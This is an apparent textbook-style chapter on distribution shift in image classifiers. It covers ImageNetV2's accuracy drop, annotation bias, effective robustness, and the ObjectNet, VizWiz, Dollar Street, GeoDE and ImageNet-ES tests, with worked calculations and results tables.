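Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides puts accuracy on the probit scale, where it is a linear function of skill. This is true for both test sets, so on that scale a network's new accuracy is also a linear function of its old accuracy.

If σ is 1 in both sets and the average difficulty of the new set is 0.5 higher, every network's probit score falls by 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The table compares the result with real scores, including those of Fisher vectors, a method older than the neural networks.

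| | Original accuracy | Accuracy from the difficulty model | Measured on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 23.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.5% | 72.2% |

The value 0.5 was chosen to fit these scores, but that single number reproduces all four drops to within 1.5 points. Recht and colleagues caution that the model is an illustration and may not be the true explanation. Still, it shows that a moderate rise in difficulty is enough to produce the drop, the preserved order and the linear trend.

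### A bias in the matching

Matching selection frequencies should have made the two test sets equally hard. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the remaining difference to the matching itself. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible annotators who would accept it. When two images have the same estimate, the one from the pool with higher selection frequencies overall probably has the higher true frequency.

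They compare this to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains only two-headed coins and another only fair ones, and somebody flips every coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times, so it will seem to match a two-headed coin. Reviewing those ten flips can't reveal the mistake, but flipping the coin ten more times almost certainly would.

To see how this lowers accuracy, suppose there are only two kinds of picture, clear and doubtful. Annotators accept a clear picture 90% of the time and a doubtful one 60% of the time. ImageNet has already been through a vote, so 80% of its pictures are clear, compared with 30% of the unfiltered Flickr candidates. A model correctly classifies 85% of clear pictures and 55% of doubtful ones from either source.

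A clear picture gets exactly 8 votes out of 10 with probability 19.4%, and a doubtful one with probability 12.1%. Among ImageNet pictures with 8 votes, the clear share is therefore

0.8 × 19.4% / (0.8 × 19.4% + 0.2 × 12.1%) = 86.5%

For Flickr candidates, the same calculation with 0.3 and 0.7 gives 40.7%.

| Pictures with 8 votes out of 10 | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Measured selection frequency | 0.80 | 0.80 |
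| Share that are clear | 86.5% | 40.7% |
| True selection frequency | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Model's accuracy | 81% | 67% |

Suppose a team builds a whole test set by matching every possible tally in this way. Only 61% of the new pictures are clear, instead of 80%, and the model scores 73% instead of 79%. The drop comes entirely from the different mix of clear and doubtful pictures, but the team can't detect the problem from the tallies because they match perfectly. With 40 annotators per picture instead of 10, the same procedure would leave a gap of only about half a point between the model's scores.

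Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a continuous range of pictures. They assume that true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with parameters (α, β) for Flickr and (α + 1, β) for ImageNet. With n annotators per picture, the matched set is a mixture in which ImageNet's distribution has weight n / (n + α + β) and Flickr's has the rest. For α = β = 2 and ten annotators, the mixture is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. The Flickr share shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

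### Measuring the votes again

To see whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues showed pictures from both test sets to new workers, with 40 annotators for each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first study, the new pictures had a slightly higher frequency, at 73% against 71%. The new workers selected pictures from both sets more often, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and hired only people with a good record. But the workers did not know which set a picture came from, so this alone should not have favoured the originals.

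The votes from the first study also show signs of the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the original annotators per picture, the accuracy gap grew from about 12 points to 14, as it should if noisy votes cause part of it. When they used half of the votes for matching and checked the result with the other half, the new set's average selection frequency fell from 0.71 to 0.69. In the middle bins that Recht and colleagues had published, networks scored about 20 points lower on new pictures than on original pictures with the same measured selection frequency. The bias would produce such a difference, because the same measured frequency corresponds to a lower true frequency in the new set.

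Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what networks would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched the original's. They did this in three ways, each of which removes more of the noise:

| Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the new pictures to match the original's tallies out of 40 | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the leftover bias by leaving out one annotator at a time (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
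| Fit curves for the true selection frequencies and for accuracy at each frequency, allowing for noise in the votes | 3.6 points |

The last estimate has a margin of 1.5 points either way and depends on the choice of curves, although it changed little when the team made them more or less flexible. By this estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The remaining gap may shrink further, because some annotators accept more pictures than others, which adds noise that the correction leaves out. The original pictures have also passed two votes, held several years apart by workers whose standards may have differed, while the new ones have passed only one.

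The correction changes the explanation of the drop, because the claim that the two tests contain equally difficult pictures no longer holds. Networks still lose almost 12 points on correctly labelled photographs, their order remains the same, and their old and new scores still follow a straight line. The slope of that line is now 1.01 with a margin of 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that later networks gained more on the new test than on the old. A slope of 1 still means that their progress carried over in full, so the case against adaptive overfitting mostly stands.

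For a deployed camera, the dependence on selection frequency probably matters more than the 3.6 points, since no annotators remove its doubtful frames.

### Effective robustness

Because of the straight line, a higher score on the shifted test is not enough to show that a network is robust. A network that is more accurate overall usually scores higher on that test too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

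They therefore measure each model against what its source accuracy would lead one to expect. First they take a group of baseline models, trained on the standard ImageNet data without any special measures for robustness. They convert every accuracy a to the logit scale:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

This stretches the ends of the range, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. It has much the same effect as the probit scale. They then fit a straight line through the baseline models,

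logit(expected target accuracy) = m × logit(source accuracy) + b

and convert the result back to an ordinary percentage. **Effective robustness** is the model's actual target accuracy minus this expected accuracy.

Suppose the fit gives m = 1 and b = −0.57. A model with 75% source accuracy has a logit of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Its expected target logit is 1.10 − 0.57 = 0.53, or 63% accuracy. If the model scores 70% on the target set, its effective robustness is 7 points.

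On the same line, a model with 90% source accuracy has an expected target accuracy of 84%. If it scores exactly that, its accuracy gap is 6 points, while a model that drops from 75% to 63% has a gap of 12. Both have an effective robustness of zero, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that a method has made a network more robust.

Effective robustness can also be misleading on its own. A training method might lower source accuracy by 20 points and target accuracy by 10, which could put the model above the line while making it worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in target accuracy from adding a method to a model. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

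### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 baselines, 86 that used some technique for robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Most of the conditions were synthetic shifts, in which software alters existing pictures by adding noise, blur or fog, or by making small changes designed to fool a network. The natural shifts used unaltered pictures, including those in ImageNetV2, photographs of household objects and frames from videos.

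On ImageNetV2, the baseline models fell almost exactly on the line, with an r² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) that rounds to 1.00. The fit was looser on other sets, with an r² as low as 0.83 on one small set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

Many techniques made networks more robust to synthetic shifts, but that robustness rarely carried over to natural ones. Among the models outside the baseline group, the correlation between average accuracy on altered pictures and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation and 0 is none. For alterations designed to fool a network, the correlation was −0.05.

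Averages could hide a few useful synthetic tests, so the team checked them one at a time. Accuracy on brightened pictures had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But networks trained on brightened pictures were not substantially more robust to natural shifts between datasets. Similarly, training on strongly coloured pictures cut the accuracy drop on such pictures from 12 points to 1, but only cut the drop between neighbouring video frames from 19 to 18.

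Some techniques helped with particular natural shifts. Networks trained to resist small deliberate changes gave more consistent answers across neighbouring video frames and averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video test. However, the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that the ordinary ResNet-50 gave more correct answers on average. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other depictions, one method that uses another network to distort training pictures reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points, but it gave no such benefit on ImageNetV2.

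More varied training data was the only measure that helped across several natural shifts. Even so, the gains on ImageNetV2 were small:

| Training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Pictures from 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 points |
| 1 billion Instagram pictures | 1.5 points |
| 300 million pictures from a Google collection, with a network that also learned from its own guesses | 1.1 points |
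| The same Google collection, with an ordinary ResNet-101 | −0.2 points |

Since ResNet-101 gained nothing from 300 million pictures, size alone isn't enough. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet training set, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the line. This suggests that more pictures of the same kind move a network along the line, while a different kind of data can lift it above. But the experiment only tested training sets smaller than ImageNet, so it can't rule out an effect that begins with much larger ones.

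Some networks trained on the large collections gained up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but nobody outside the companies could check how many paintings and sculptures the training data contained. If a network had already seen such pictures in training, ImageNet-R was less of a shift for it, and its score is weaker evidence that it can handle one.

### Where the line holds and where it breaks

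All this depends on baseline models following a clear trend. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for one across a wider range of tasks. They found strong correlations between source and target accuracy on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife camera photographs, and a synthetic task that involves estimating an object's orientation. The trend held across model architectures, training settings, amounts of data and training durations.

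The correlation was weaker for some synthetic alterations of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. Miller and colleagues suggest an explanation using a model in which the data follow bell curves in many dimensions. In this model, the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Where the correlation is weak, a network's source accuracy is a poor predictor of its target accuracy, so effective robustness has no reliable baseline.

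When source and target accuracies fall close to a line, that line may also help an engineer who has no labels from the deployed camera. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) examines how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. The engineer plots agreement on target pictures against agreement on source pictures for many pairs, then uses the resulting line in place of the unknown accuracy line. This works only if the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept, and unlabelled pictures alone cannot prove that they do.

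More recent work questions whether the correlation is positive in general. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that two common conditions, wrong labels and nuisance features (details irrelevant to the correct answer), can together reverse it, so that networks with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. A network can fit a wrongly labelled picture by relying on an irrelevant detail, such as a patch of background. This may do little harm while backgrounds stay as they were in the source, but it can cause errors when they change. For a simple linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the target error that depends on the label noise and the nuisance features. They report that the reversal can also happen when a network learns an easy shortcut instead of a more complex but reliable pattern.

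This is consistent with the ImageNetV2 results. ImageNet's labels contain errors too, but both test sets use web photographs, so details irrelevant to the label probably changed little between them. A fixed camera can change almost all of those details at once. An engineer who picks the network with the highest ImageNet score for such a camera is assuming that the linear trend between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy extends to the camera's images. The engineer can check this by testing several networks on the same few hundred labelled frames.

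## Household photographs: ObjectNet, VizWiz and Dollar Street

ImageNetV2's pictures still came from people who had chosen to put them online. Such people usually photograph things the right way up and in their normal places, and check that the picture is sharp. They also tend to live in richer countries. Three test sets of household objects each remove one of these regularities. ObjectNet's photographers put objects at random angles in random rooms, blind people took the VizWiz pictures, and Dollar Street shows the belongings of poor families as well as rich ones.

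### ObjectNet: random angles, random rooms

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) hired workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. The instructions named each object in a few words, nearly always without a picture, which might have steered workers towards a typical example. Workers carried the object to an assigned kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The phone's screen showed which of 50 rotations to use by displaying the outline of a box, with labels for parts such as the front and top of a chair. Workers matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

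Software chose the room, viewpoint and rotation for each ObjectNet photograph at random, so the surroundings help a network identify the object much less than they do in web photographs. The pictures are easier than ImageNet's in other respects, because the object is usually near the centre and rarely hidden.

ObjectNet's team collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 classes with about 160 pictures each. In 23% of the original pictures, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Another large group came from places where many Mechanical Turk workers share the same rooms. The checkers rejected a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, because a stricter check would have favoured pictures that are easy to recognise, as ImageNet's voting did.

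ImageNet contains 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes. Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of these classes than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 classified only 29% of these ObjectNet pictures correctly. Seven people named the objects in the scenes correctly about 95% of the time, so information missing from the pictures can explain only a small part of the drop.

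### How much each control matters

To find the cause, Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across rooms, viewpoints and rotations. For each class, they ranked the rooms by accuracy, then averaged the accuracy for every class's best room, every class's second-best room, and so on. They did the same for viewpoints and rotations.

| Control | Options | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
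| Background | 4 rooms | 15 points |
| Viewpoint | 3 angles | 15 points |
| Rotation | 50 rotations | 20 points |

The ObjectNet paper attributes much of the drop to the three controls, because accuracy under only the best conditions came close to ImageNet accuracy.

The ranking exaggerates these effects, because a condition can rank high or low partly by chance. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If the room made no difference to a class with 29% accuracy, the accuracy measured in each room would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 40), or 7.2 points. The best and worst of four such results differ on average by 2.06 standard deviations, or 15 points, which is as large as the reported effect of background. For three viewpoints, the same calculation gives between 10 and 11 points.

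Chance matters less for classes that the network almost always gets wrong, such as plates and French presses, so these figures are somewhat too high as averages. Still, the differences in the table are better read as upper limits than as measurements. A fairer test would use half of each class's pictures to choose its best and worst rooms and the other half to measure the difference. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points doesn't depend on the ranking.

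ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its pictures, but the team made one exception to test whether training on a few of them would help. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, 45% with 16, and 50% with 64. Across 11 other datasets, 8 pictures per class had added about 37 points on average. A network's last layer only combines features that the earlier layers extract. If those features change when a chair is upside down, a new last layer can't do much about it. Retraining the whole network might have helped more, but the team didn't try that.

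### What cropping recovers

ObjectNet's photographs include objects other than the labelled one. A picture of a chair may also show a table, a lamp and a rug, and a network that predicts "lamp" is marked wrong. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that the original test did not separate recognising an object from finding it. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, then ran six networks on only the boxed areas.

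Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the full pictures. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. But Borji's scores on full pictures were lower than those Barbu and colleagues had published, possibly because he did not average each network's answers over several altered copies of a picture. Accuracy on the boxes was only 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores. He estimates that even adding 30 points to the published scores would leave them at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping, with a different family of networks.

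Cropping removes competing objects and most of the background, but it also makes the target larger. Fatima and colleagues found that size alone can change accuracy a great deal, so the accuracy regained by cropping can't be credited only to removing clutter. The accuracy loss that remains after cropping is better evidence that rotation, viewpoint and unusual examples matter, because cropping doesn't change them.

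Cropping can also improve accuracy when there is no distribution shift. Borji took 1,000 COCO pictures of ten kinds of object, fine-tuned one copy of ResNet-18 on full pictures and another on crops, and tested each on held-out pictures of the kind it had trained on. The model scored 66.9% on full pictures and 78% on crops. Some of the gain on ObjectNet therefore probably arises because cropping makes the task easier. A deployed camera would also need a detector to draw the boxes, since no person is there to do it, and detectors make mistakes.

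While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, classes that are hard to tell apart (such as bath towels and hand towels), and many objects he thought people would struggle to name. This is hard to reconcile with human accuracy of 95%. Neither is firm evidence, since the 95% figure comes from only seven annotators, who looked at whole scenes, and Borji's account is one researcher's impression.

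ObjectNet is mainly a case of covariate shift, since a teapot lying on its side in a bathroom is still a teapot. Class frequencies play little part, because Barbu and colleagues kept the classes fairly even by offering workers the less common objects more often. The meaning of the label changes mostly in images with several objects, where the correct label depends on which object the worker was told to photograph.

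### Pictures by people who can't check them

ObjectNet's workers had to confirm on their phones that each picture was not too blurry. Blind photographers can't check this by eye. For years, many have sent their photographs to services where sighted people describe the contents. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, published more than 39,000 such pictures with five captions each. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, then recorded which of six flaws each picture had and whether its content could be recognised.

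In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) used this collection to build VizWiz-Classification, a test of 8,900 pictures in 200 ImageNet classes. They kept a picture if at least two of its five captions contained one of their chosen class names. Workers, usually three per picture, then ticked every listed object they could see, and a majority vote determined the labels. More than a third of the pictures have several correct labels, and a network gets credit for any of them, so Borji's complaint about ObjectNet doesn't apply here.

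The caption search also excludes photographs so poor that people can't name anything in them, because their captions contain no class name. The test therefore understates how often a blind person's photograph is useless to any model.

Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 networks. Thirty had standard ImageNet training, 60 used a robustness technique, and 10 had trained on more data. The table gives the average loss for each flaw and the accuracy of VOLO-D5, the best network in the study.

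| Flaw | Pictures | Average loss compared with clean pictures | VOLO-D5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("clean") | 3,949 | – | 59.7% |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points | 55.4% |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 points | 56.9% |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 points | 54.7% |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points | 53.1% |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 points | 49.6% |
| Obscured | 169 | 17.5 points | 40.8% |
| Any of these flaws | 5,193 | 10.3 points | 51.8% |

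These losses do not measure the effect of each flaw separately, because a picture can have several flaws and people may photograph different things in the dark than in daylight. The groups of dark, bright and obscured pictures are also small.

The comparison between clean and flawed pictures probably understates the effect of poor quality, because the two groups overlap. Only 7,147 pictures have flaw labels, but the groups add up to 9,142, so about 2,000 pictures must be in both. Two votes out of five were enough for either verdict, so a picture that two people called flawless and two others called blurred counts as both.

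Even so, poor image quality explains less than half of the drop from ImageNet. On average, networks scored 41.9 points lower on flawed VizWiz pictures than on ImageNet, and 31.6 points lower on clean ones. VOLO-D5, for example, scored 87.0% on ImageNet and 59.7% on the clean pictures. Part of this difference may come from the choice of classes, since the standard ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes and VizWiz-Classification only 200. The rest probably comes from what the pictures show and how they show it. Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues point out in *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers* that blind and sighted people's photographs differ in background clutter, scale, viewpoint and occlusion as well as in image quality.

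The class frequencies also differ. The largest class in VizWiz-Classification has 1,311 pictures and the smallest has 4, whereas ImageNet's validation set is balanced. Bafghi and Gurari divided the classes into 10 frequent, 90 common and 100 rare. Networks did best on the frequent classes and about equally well on the other two groups. Label shift therefore can't explain the drop and, if anything, raised the overall score. The drop comes mainly from covariate shift, with some information loss in the worst pictures.

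Training had much the same effects as Taori and colleagues had found on other natural shifts. Training on more data gave 3.7 points of effective robustness between ImageNet and VizWiz-Classification, compared with 0.1 for the robustness techniques. Neither did much to change the drop in accuracy between clean and flawed VizWiz pictures. Scores on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures that software has blurred, brightened or otherwise damaged, also did not reliably predict performance on flawed VizWiz pictures. For each point that networks gained on ImageNet-C, they gained only about 0.56 points on the flawed pictures, or 0.42 for blur alone.

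A blind shopper also needs more than a class name such as "bottle". Vision-language models, which take pictures and answer in free text, can try to read the brand and flavour. The website a11y-paradise summarises a test of four such models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,859 VizWiz product photographs, 1,130 of them low quality. Four researchers checked 7,436 captions for the product's type, brand and variety, and related the errors to blur, framing, rotation and product features such as curved labels. Checking these details suits the task better than using ImageNet classes, because a caption can correctly identify a bottle but name the wrong medicine.

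### Dollar Street: the same name for a different object

Photographers for Dollar Street, a project of the educational foundation Gapminder, photographed everyday things such as beds, soap and toothbrushes in homes around the world and recorded each family's income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used 20,455 of these pictures, in 117 classes, to test commercial recognition services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, as well as a ResNet-101 trained on public data. Because the services use their own vocabularies, people judged whether any of a system's first five answers matched Dollar Street's name for the object.

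Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 points lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and each system showed the same pattern. Average accuracy was also about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled a bar of soap as food in a picture from a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month.

Income and country are closely related, so DeVries and colleagues repeated the income comparison using only the 2,221 pictures from India. Accuracy still rose with income. Each income group had only about 200 pictures, so its accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, but the result suggests that income matters within a country as well as between countries.

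They trace the problem partly to where training pictures come from. ImageNet, COCO and another large collection, OpenImages, contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. The search language also matters. On Flickr, the Hindi words for "wedding" and "spices" return pictures that look quite different from those for the English words. ImageNet's translated queries did not include Hindi.

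The lower scores in poor homes result from several kinds of shift. The Nepalese soap is an example of covariate shift, because the bar is still soap but looks unlike the soap in most training pictures. A toothbrush in a home without a bathroom is another example, because its surroundings are unusual even if the toothbrush is ordinary.

Other errors come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps things cool. Under ImageNet's rule, the same picture would be labeled "pot". P(y | x) has therefore changed, and a network that correctly answers "pot" may still be marked wrong. The people who judged the answers all lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues thought this had very little effect, but it could matter for objects like these.

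Class frequencies may also differ with income, because a family without a dishwasher can't photograph one. DeVries and colleagues put about the same number of pictures in each income group but did not adjust for the mix of classes, so label shift could account for some of the 10 points.

Later work on Dollar Street makes it easier to separate these causes. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 of the pictures with three typical examples of their class and marked differences in pose, size, occlusion and style. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) labels each picture with both the object's ordinary name and its function, so a straw mat filed under "bed" becomes a "straw mat" with the function "object used for sleeping". A tester can then tell whether a model failed to recognise the mat or just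 called it something other than "bed". This is especially useful with vision-language models, since they don't have to pick a name from a list.

*The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) released a larger edition of 38,479 pictures that anyone may use for training. According to MLCommons' *Dollar Street* page, the edition covers 63 countries and 289 topics. Some of the homes have no internet access, so pictures of their belongings would be unlikely to turn up in a web search.

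### GeoDE: good photographs from six regions

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, removed more of the alternative explanations for differences in accuracy between regions. They paid more than 4,500 people in six regions for 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, at a cost of $1.08 per picture. They asked for a single object in good light, unblurred and unobstructed, filling at least a quarter of the frame. The pictures are spread roughly evenly across classes and regions. Differences in accuracy between regions should therefore come mostly from the objects and their surroundings, rather than from class frequencies or poor photography.

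The team tested CLIP, which was trained on captioned web pictures, and a second network whose last layer they had trained on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

| Network | Europe | Americas | West Asia | Southeast Asia | East Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.8% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 62.7% |

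Both networks scored about 7 points lower on images from Africa than on images from Europe. Some classes varied far more. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia.

With 40 classes and six regions, some large differences would arise by chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore randomly divided the pictures into six groups 500 times and recorded how much accuracy varied between the groups. For 31 of the 40 classes, accuracy in the best or worst region fell outside the range that covers 95% of the random results. This was still true of 21 classes under a stricter limit that allows for testing 40 classes at once. Barbu and colleagues' ranking of rooms has no such check, so the evidence that region matters in GeoDE is stronger than the evidence that background matters in ObjectNet.

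GeoDE's team received too few photos of stoves until it told workers that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface counted. The dataset probably leaves out the poorest homes, since workers needed a phone and had to take the pictures through an app. This may be one reason its regional gap is smaller than Dollar Street's.

### Has progress on ImageNet narrowed the gap?

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 networks on ObjectNet and Dollar Street, from early ResNets to the largest CLIP models of the time. For each point gained on ImageNet, networks gained 1.46 points on ObjectNet but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet, which had looked constant in 2019, was therefore shrinking.

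The accuracy gap between regions did not shrink. ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE, while the best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5 points. On Dollar Street, the gap more than tripled from the least to the most accurate networks, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in the two regions, and a better ImageNet score did not predict a smaller gap.

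Some of the tripling may be arithmetic, because a network that gets almost everything wrong can't be much worse in Africa than in Europe. Suppose a weak network scores 10% in Europe and 5% in Africa, a difference of 0.75 on the logit scale. If a stronger network scores 50% in Europe and the logit difference stays the same, it scores 32% in Africa. The gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 18 without any change in how much harder the African pictures are. People in the less accurate region still notice the gap in points, though.

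Neither larger networks nor larger training sets reduced the regional gap, and the usual robustness techniques gave small or mixed results. Richards and colleagues had more success when they retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network on part of Dollar Street:

| | Dollar Street accuracy | Largest regional gap | GeoDE accuracy | Largest regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
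| After | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

If the best and worst regions on Dollar Street are equally far from the average, the gap between them also shrank on the logit scale, from about 1.0 to 0.3, so the reduction is not just arithmetic. The GeoDE result is more persuasive than the Dollar Street result because the network was not trained on any GeoDE pictures.

The same treatment had raised ResNet-152 on ObjectNet only from 29% to 50%. The two experiments used different networks and different amounts of training data, so the comparison is only suggestive. On Dollar Street, the existing features already held most of the information the network needed, and it had to learn which objects count as a bed or a refrigerator. On ObjectNet, the names were the same as before, so the difficulty was probably in the features.

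## ImageNet-ES: the same pictures taken again under other light and exposure

ObjectNet, VizWiz and Dollar Street changed the objects, the rooms and the photographers at once, so they can't show how much of a network's accuracy depends on the camera. A cleaner test photographs the same picture many times, changing only the light and the camera settings. Before anyone did this with a real camera, researchers simulated these changes by editing existing image files.

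### Damage added by software

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C this way. Their software applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five strengths. The list covers noise, blur, weather (snow, frost and fog) and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Some kinds hide an object more than others, so they compare each network with AlexNet. For each kind of damage,

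corruption error = (sum of the network's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, which is 100% for AlexNet by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%.

That gain partly reflects ResNet-50's lower error rate on undamaged pictures (23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet). If ResNet-50's error rate rises through 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% as fog thickens, and AlexNet's through 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, ResNet-50's corruption error is the ratio of the totals, 250/350, or 71%. But compared with undamaged pictures, ResNet-50's error rates have risen by a total of 130.5 points and AlexNet's by 132.5, so the fog harms both networks about equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made this second comparison and found little change from AlexNet to the ResNets.

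Newer networks still lose accuracy on edited pictures. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six versions of CLIP and DINOv2. Simulated frosted glass reduced accuracy by 9.4% for a zero-shot ImageNet classifier, one that had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

Editing a finished file can't reproduce what happens when a camera receives too little light. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has random noise of about 1%. If software darkens the file to a sixteenth of its brightness, the noise is still about 1% of the signal. If the camera instead receives a sixteenth of the light, the pixel collects 625 photons and the noise is 4%, and the camera then brightens, smooths and compresses the result. ImageNet-C tests noise and brightness separately, but doesn't combine them as a camera does.

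An edit can't undo information loss either, so ImageNet-C can't show whether a different exposure would have helped.

### A camera pointed at a screen

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, a paper from Seoul National University, tests real exposures with ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 captures. The researchers put a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room. They displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, and photographed each one at different exposures, with the lamps on and with them off.

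| | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ISO | 200, 800, 3,200, 12,800 | 250, 2,000, 16,000 |
| Shutter speed (seconds) | 0.4, 1/20, 1/160, 1/1,250 | 1/4, 1/60, 1/1,000 |
| Aperture | f/5, f/9, f/13, f/20 | f/5, f/9, f/16 |
| Manual settings | 64 | 27 |
| Auto exposure shots per lighting condition | 5 | 5 |
| Captures | 138,000 | 64,000 |

In the test half, the brightest setting lets in 2,560 times as much light as the darkest and amplifies the signal 64 times as much. Some captures lose so much information that the object is no longer visible. The rest are examples of covariate shift.

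### Catching mistakes and training against them

A deployed system could withhold its answer if it could tell that a picture was too unusual for the network. Several methods score pictures for this purpose, mostly to catch objects from unfamiliar classes. The ImageNet-ES paper tested whether five such scores could identify the captures that EfficientNet-B0, a small network, got wrong. ViM, the best of the five at catching unfamiliar objects, accepted many captures from settings where the network was almost always wrong. The oldest method, which uses the network's confidence as the score, separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

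The team also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on different mixtures of pictures. Some mixtures used software edits such as DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort pictures heavily. In others, captures from the validation half replaced half of the training pictures.

| Fine-tuning pictures | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, cropped and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
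| Originals with heavy edits | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half originals, half captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half originals, half captures, with heavy edits | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

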